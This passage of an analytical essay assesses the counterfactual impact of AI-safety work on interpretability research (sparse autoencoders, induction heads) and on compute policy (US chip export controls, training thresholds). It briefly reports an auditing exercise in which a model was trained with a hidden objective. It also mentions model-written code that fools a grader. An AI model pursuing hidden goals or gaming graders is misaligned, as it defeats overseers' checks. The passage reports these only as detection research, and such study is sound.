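But the choice also had technical reasons, which other researchers would probably have run into. Anthropic spent significant time trying to train models without superposition and gave up because neurons still responded to several things. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has only one neuron, which can be on or off. Four equally common situations, A to D, each lead to a different next word. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three, so its average loss is ¾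 ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours a neuron that responds to two situations.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from a different random start. A typical feature in the first model had a correlation of 0.72 with the most similar feature in the second, compared with 0.46 for neurons. If the same features turn up in different models, other people could have found them without Olah telling them to look.

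*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) weakened that evidence. It reports that standard measures of an autoencoder's quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and for ones with random weights, which have learned nothing. Good scores therefore can't show that the features are ones the model learned to use.

An older community also gives some idea of the baseline. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how researchers in natural language processing were already studying the insides of language models when a separate group, with close ties to AI safety, formed around the word "mechanistic". They distinguish four uses of the word: research that makes causal claims about a model's workings, any research on a model's insides, the work of the newer community, and the whole field of interpretability.

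They also describe how the newer community sometimes rediscovered what the older one knew. Activation patching illustrates how close the two communities were. In this method, researchers replace some of a model's activations with those from another input and see whether the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a form of causal mediation analysis, which Jesse Vig and others had applied to language models in 2020.

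So people would have looked inside language models anyway, and would have had causal experiments to do it with. Olah and his colleagues seem to have redirected some of the field's effort toward breaking models down into features, and perhaps influenced who joined the field. That is a smaller impact than inventing the study of models' internals, but it could still involve hundreds of careers.

### A change of course that didn't last

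In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda now led, reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical test. The test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the detector hadn't seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations, did this very well. Detectors that used an autoencoder's features did worse, and training autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

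The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it didn't consider them useless. In December 2025, it went further and argued for a "pragmatic" approach: choosing a concrete safety problem and using the simplest method that works, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The first of these announcements came less than 18 months after Nanda's replication of Anthropic's result.

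A redirection has less impact if people later reverse it, because its effects mostly stop accumulating. Suppose 100 researchers spend half their time on sparse autoencoders for 18 months, then return to the work they would otherwise have done. The redirection has moved 75 researcher-years of work, and its value is what they learned in that time minus what they would have learned on other projects.

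A reversal also doesn't completely restore the baseline. The researchers have new skills and software, and they know something about where the method fails, which somebody else might otherwise have had to spend those years finding out. Only some of the field has turned away, since Anthropic still frequently uses tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, when it assesses new models.

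### What the tools add to reading the transcript

Anthropic's own researchers have since questioned how much those tools add. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, an automated system for explaining odd behaviour in AI models. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then makes 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, one experiment at a time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. For example, if a model makes a coding error because some parameter names are misleading, renaming the parameters should prevent it.

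The researchers used these results to test three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about another model's activations), and a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words). Each AI agent read a transcript and estimated the chance that a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the tools up to five times.

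No agent with a tool did better than one that had only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of agents. It also held when the researchers tried to get the agents to use the tools better. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered.

This experiment measures a tool's counterfactual impact directly, with the transcript-only agent as the baseline. It also suggests why a tool can seem more useful than it is. The tools' output often described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour correctly, but both were usually already visible in the transcript. The output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. It sometimes helped the agent, but at other times it missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

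Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple. In Anthropic's published safety assessments, researchers usually apply the tools to more complicated behaviour, such as code written to fool a grader, and ask what the model believed. The tools might be more useful for such behaviour. But most of the assessments include no comparison with someone who has only read the transcript, so nobody can generally tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but would treat any causal claim based on them as no more than suggestive.

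The result counts against only one use of interpretability. It provides little evidence about linear probes, which had worked well for DeepMind. But it makes it harder to argue that the years spent on sparse autoencoders have already improved AI safety.

### Induction heads and faster architectures

Interpretability might also have sped up AI capabilities. The usual example begins with induction heads, which Anthropic researchers described in 2021 and 2022. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

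At the time, other researchers were trying to replace attention, the part of a transformer that compares every word with every other. Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced an alternative called H3. They had tested earlier alternatives on two artificial tasks, one based on induction heads, and found them bad at recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text. They designed H3 to do both.

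An overlapping group introduced Hyena in February 2023, also drawing on tasks from mechanistic interpretability. They reported that it matched a transformer's quality with 20% less computing power for training, on texts of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

Anthropic's work on induction heads likely sped up one line of capabilities research slightly. Both groups cite it, but Fu and his colleagues could have found most of the same weaknesses without it, perhaps a little later. H3's other task, associative recall, tests much the same ability by asking a model to return the value that went with a given key, and machine learning researchers had used versions of it for years. Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer, although some later models combine attention with related designs.

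The critic whose friends had tried sparse autoencoders had also warned that successful interpretability could help capabilities. Around the end of 2024, he gave this claim only a 10 to 30% chance of being right, though he wouldn't have been very surprised if interpretability one day led to a much more efficient kind of AI.

### Did the safety community make it grow faster?

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026), the former journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that he had been wrong in 2015 to dismiss people who worried about AI. One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a self-described outsider, accepted that those people had been right about how fast AI would progress but doubted that they had changed much. He thought AI companies would have paid for interpretability anyway, because customers don't want a black box. He also thought researchers were still far from understanding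 more than a few parts of a model at a time.

Someone replied that interpretability tools had already identified misaligned models in tests, citing a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The sceptic objected that the successful teams might only have searched the training data. Some of them did use sparse autoencoders, but the fourth team lacked both the internals and the data, so it isn't possible to tell from their results which made the difference.

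Another participant then pointed out that the two were discussing different things. Interpretability could be making good progress even if the safety community had done nothing to start it earlier or make it grow faster. The sceptic said he doubted both the progress and the community's part in it.

In response, his opponent compared citations of each AI company's recent interpretability papers with an independent site's ratings of its safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of the rest. If customer demand were the main reason for this research, companies selling similar products should do similar amounts of it. The comparison suggests that the amount also depends on a company's founders and staff.

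It is weak evidence, though. It covers only a few companies, the citation counts for Anthropic are incomplete, and companies may score well on safety partly because they publish this kind of research. It also can't show what Anthropic's interpretability researchers would have done elsewhere. Olah, for example, was working on interpretability at Google before Anthropic existed.

The history of sparse autoencoders is more informative because we can see who did the work and who paid for it. The sceptic's view is hard to maintain for this method, since safety-minded groups did nearly all of the work that turned it into a practical tool for language models, and there is little sign that a company was about to do the same for its customers. His view is more plausible for interpretability as a whole, because the older community was already studying language models without much help from AI safety.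 And if the tools reveal little beyond what people can learn from reading a transcript, getting them a year or more sooner may not have been worth much.

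## Compute policy: chip controls and training thresholds

A country has only one set of export rules at a time, so we can't compare it with a rival version, as we can when two groups publish the same interpretability method a month apart. To work out what a policy changed, we have to rely on earlier policies, the proposals its designers wrote beforehand and what officials remember of the arguments.

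Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Anyone can copy data or an algorithm for almost nothing, but chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and the best ones come from few places. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, found 94 firms that made or planned to make chips with transistors of 180 nanometres or smaller, but only three at 5 nanometres, the most advanced size at the time. A factory for 5-nanometre chips cost more than $10 billion, and up to 80% of that went on equipment. Firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan sold over 90% of the equipment, and only the Dutch company ASML made the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips.

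The United States has restricted which chips China can buy, and several governments have written laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

### Before October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. Exporters could apply for a licence, but officials would normally refuse.

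Most of the tools were already in use. In May 2019, the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, the listing did much less damage than the administration had promised, because companies argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't US exports. In 2020, officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made anywhere with American technology. They could then stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei.

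The administration also pressed the Netherlands to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and the Dutch government had declined to renew ASML's export licence by the time Khan and Flynn wrote in April 2020. That December, the United States blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, according to the timeline in CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. So AI safety researchers weren't needed to come up with the idea of using chips against China.

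Some people with an interest in AI safety were working on the same problem. Saif Khan was at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy, which also funded a lot of AI safety research. Carrick Flynn and CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early centre of research on risks from advanced AI. But Khan and Flynn based their case on weapons, surveillance and human rights, and said hardly anything about losing control of AI.

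They also recommended narrower controls than the 2022 rule imposed. They wanted strict controls on chipmaking equipment, which they estimated would cut China's share of world capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. But they thought democracies should keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, because Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Chinese factories. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also aimed to keep China dependent on imported chips. The 2022 rule denied AI chips even to ordinary Chinese companies, so the part most relevant to AI went beyond CSET's best-known proposals.

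### Inside the White House

By 2021, Matheny, Khan and two other CSET authors, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, had joined the Biden administration. Chris McGuire had joined too, after leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and which also recommended controls. The group had instructions as early as the transition to start work on restricting chipmaking equipment. The Wire China calls the restrictions on AI chips a "critical extension" of that plan.

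The fullest account of what followed is the Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (2026), which also relies on interviews. The technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) assumed that AI capabilities would grow exponentially with compute, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. Senior officials approved their strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and a first plan was ready by the end of the year.

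Getting agreement then took about ten months. The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC. The Treasury, and to a lesser extent Commerce, doubted that the United States could slow China down for long, and preferred to keep China dependent on American technology. That is close to Khan and Flynn's argument for continuing to sell chips. President Biden sided with the NSC. China's military exercises in response to Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan made it politically easier to act.

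Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) makes the strongest claim for the analysts' influence, which is that the controls gave every sign of having been "carefully directed" by CSET. The interviews support part of this. Several former officials name Chhabra as a key architect, and one from Commerce, which was more sceptical of the policy, says Chhabra knew exactly what he wanted from his first day. But people in these jobs had bosses who also wanted to compete with China. Biden told his staff to "go for the jugular" on economic and technological competition in general, though he asked for the controls to be narrow.

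Safety-minded analysts are also hard to distinguish from national-security officials, because the same people were both. Without CSET's alumni, other China experts would have filled their jobs.

### Three baselines

| Without these analysts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The same controls, later | Both parties in Congress wanted tough controls, and ChatGPT appeared within eight weeks of the rule | Treasury and Commerce officials had serious doubts |
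| Narrower controls | Officials already had working restrictions on Huawei, SMIC and ASML's machines | The Pentagon wanted to deny China the most advanced chips |
| No further controls | American chip and equipment companies stood to lose sales | The first Trump administration had already begun restricting both |

The last of these is the least likely. The most likely is probably a mixture of the other two, with narrower controls in 2022 or 2023 and something closer to the actual policy a year or two later.

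The equipment controls look like a modest speed-up, since the leadership wanted them from the start. The ban on AI chips is a better candidate for a redirection. Before ChatGPT, somebody had to be convinced enough that compute would decide who led in AI to argue with the Treasury for ten months. Many more people would have believed this after ChatGPT came out.

Even a short delay could have mattered. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. If the controls had come a year later, those companies might have had a large stockpile.

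The policy's lead time differs from the delay it imposed on China. In an invented example, a Chinese company needs a million chips and can buy 50,000 a month without controls but only 20,000 with them. Without controls, it has enough in month 20. If controls start immediately, it has enough in month 50, a delay of 30 months. If they start a year later, it already has 600,000 chips and needs another 20 months to get the rest, so it finishes in month 32, a delay of 12 months. Whoever brought the controls forward by a year would be responsible for the difference of 18 months, which is more than the 12-month lead time but much less than the full 30-month delay.

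### What happened to Chinese AI

The first chip controls were weaker than they looked. The 2022 rule covered only chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023, BIS replaced the data-exchange test with tests of total performance, performance relative to the chip's size, and whether the chip was meant for data centres. Commerce had proposed allowing a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House refused.

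Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but its revenue from the rest of the world grew faster, so China's share of the total fell from 21% to 13%.

Smuggling made up some of the difference. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but The Wire China describes a growing amount of it.

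Chinese factories have produced far fewer advanced chips than Chinese companies want. In June 2025, the Commerce Department told lawmakers that China could make only around 200,000 that year. Two months later, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, complained that the Biden rules had wrongly assumed China couldn't make enough chips to export. Taiwan's TSMC may also have made parts of some seemingly domestic Huawei chips without knowing who the customer was.

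The quality gap does not seem to have closed. Khan and Flynn wrote in 2020 that SMIC's best process was about five years behind the leaders, and Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported about the same lag for China's best chips. A steady gap is some evidence that the equipment controls worked, because China was spending heavily to catch up. But Khan and Flynn expected China to struggle even without new controls, so we can't credit the controls with the whole gap.

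The most famous objection to the controls is based on the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In December 2024, it released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips for about $5.6 million, not counting the cost of earlier research. Some people concluded that the controls had backfired, because the scarcity of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

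This is possible, but V3 is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek used a chip designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so the model shows more about that rule's loophole than about a ban. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. American companies could also read DeepSeek's paper and use the same methods with many more chips.

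Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That gap doesn't measure the delay caused by the controls, for the same reasons that the lag between open and closed models is a poor measure of lead time. Without controls, Chinese developers might have been three months behind, or level, or still seven months behind because of something else. The evidence supports a delay of some months more than it supports no effect or a lead of several years.

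When BIS tightened its rules again in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia might lose $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said total revenue would not be affected because so many other customers were waiting, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. If she is right, the controls mostly move chips from Chinese developers to their competitors. That would further complicate the case for controls for anyone concerned about AI risk in general, because they might give American companies more room to be careful but would also help them build more powerful models sooner.

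### From H20 to H200 and back

After 2023, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit within the new limits. The second Trump administration banned it in the spring of 2025, then allowed it again in August in return for 15% of the revenue. Former Biden officials say they would have eventually banned it too.

By then, most of the people who had designed the controls had left. The administration had closed the NSC's technology directorate, and BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences. Officials increasingly treated the controls as something to trade for concessions, such as Chinese exports of rare earths.

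In December 2025, Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more capable chip, to approved Chinese customers. Officials seem to have hoped that controlled sales would weaken China's push to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The Treasury had made the same argument earlier. A rule published on 15 January 2026 replaced the expectation of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China couldn't exceed half of what American customers received, independent testers had to check the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff.

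By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies hesitated after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. By November, several large companies had each obtained about 10,000, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. The number in Hong Kong was three times as many chips as the Commerce Department had expected China to make in 2025.

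Kress announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but didn't explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter. The American restrictions on these chips had become partly redundant, because Beijing would have kept many of them out anyway. But Beijing might never have been so determined to do without American chips if the United States hadn't first tried to cut off its supply.

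That same week, BIS closed a different gap, which had let Chinese companies rent banned chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China more than a set amount of compute, equivalent to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. The rule formally ended the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which nobody had ever enforced. The Treasury had been the most vocal sceptic four years earlier, but BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the NSC had written and directed the new rule.

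Controls on AI chips have therefore lasted through a change of president, and officials have extended them to rented compute, but the original aim has lasted less well. In September 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. By allowing its sale to China while refusing anything newer, the United States largely returned to the policy Sullivan had rejected.

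### Counting the operations in a training run

A training threshold uses compute to decide which AI developers have to follow a law. The usual estimate of how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a language model is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens of text it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and another four when the developer adjusts the model afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10²⁵.

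Developers faced extra government oversight at the two best-known training thresholds, 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in the European Union, as *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) explains. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ about $14 million.

The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. Companies training a model above it had to tell the government about their safety tests and security. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order gave no reason for either number, and both were to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out something better. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the main threshold arbitrary.

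*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, had already given 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple cut-off. Training GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had probably taken about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold would have exempted every existing model and covered the next generation. By then Buchanan, from CSET, was the White House's special adviser on AI, so some of the same people were close to both the chip controls and the training threshold.

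European negotiators, by contrast, chose their threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023 to cover the most advanced models already available, which were GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, according to the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

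The American threshold is ten times the European one, but the largest developers would cross it only about a year and a half later, because the compute used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. For a company that stays a little behind the leaders, the choice of threshold affects for much longer whether the law applies.

### The number that outlived its order

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished its permanent reporting rule. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, had already adopted the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

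A year later, he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act also started with 10²⁶. Legislators then amended it to follow California's law more closely, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is part of the same wave of state legislation.

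Nobody had yet shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶. In ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, people involved in writing these rules called the thresholds an imperfect starting point, while the investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size. Developers would rather measure one thing for every state, so each new law that used the number made it more convenient for the next, and a provisional figure became something like a standard, much as QWERTY did.

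Without compute thresholds, legislators would still have had other ways to choose whom to regulate. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and policing. That approach fits general models badly, since the developer doesn't know what people will use them for. The EU's Digital Services Act also offered a precedent for counting users, since it puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million users.

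Revenue was the easiest alternative to a compute threshold, and California now relies heavily on it. Very few companies both earn over $500 million a year and train frontier models, so a law with only a revenue test and a general description of advanced AI would cover many of the same developers. It would miss a well-funded new company with little revenue, at least until its revenue grew.

Tests of what models can do would come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but in 2023 the tests were new and developers could dispute the results. Anthropic later had the same trouble with its own thresholds. A law written in 2023 probably could not have relied mainly on such tests.

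Compute thresholds probably changed the form of these laws more than their timing. The EU was going to pass an AI Act anyway, and ChatGPT had made rules for general-purpose models likely. The thresholds may have mattered most because they exempted small developers clearly enough that legislators could agree to regulate the large ones.

### When a smaller model is good enough

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a limited use of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can test it yet. Outsiders can also check the amount to some extent, because large training runs need large data centres. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a good first filter for finding models that need closer attention, but that regulators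 shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and gave examples of small recent models that outperform much larger, older ones. She thought fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments use compute at all, she would prefer thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk.

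DeepSeek's V3 came out a few months later and fitted her argument. It uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The very best models still use the most compute, as Heim and Koessler could reply, but other models can be dangerous too, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous two years later when a model trained with less compute has it.

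Training thresholds also miss the gains from compute used when a model runs. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have improved answers by letting models reason for longer before they reply. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated that developers can often make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much compute each time the model runs. A model just below a threshold could then perform like one well above it, for any user willing to pay for the extra compute. SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but neither it nor the AI Act counts the compute used to run a model.

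Chip controls are less vulnerable to this, because a model that reasons for longer needs more chips to run on. But the controls have to cover chips that are good at running models as well as those that are good at training them. For a chip of its generation, the H20 was slow at training models, but its fast memory made it useful for running them, which is one reason people argued over it so much.

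The European threshold also covers more models the longer it goes without an update. It covered one or two when negotiators agreed on it, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale. The Commission can raise the threshold. In California, the technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.
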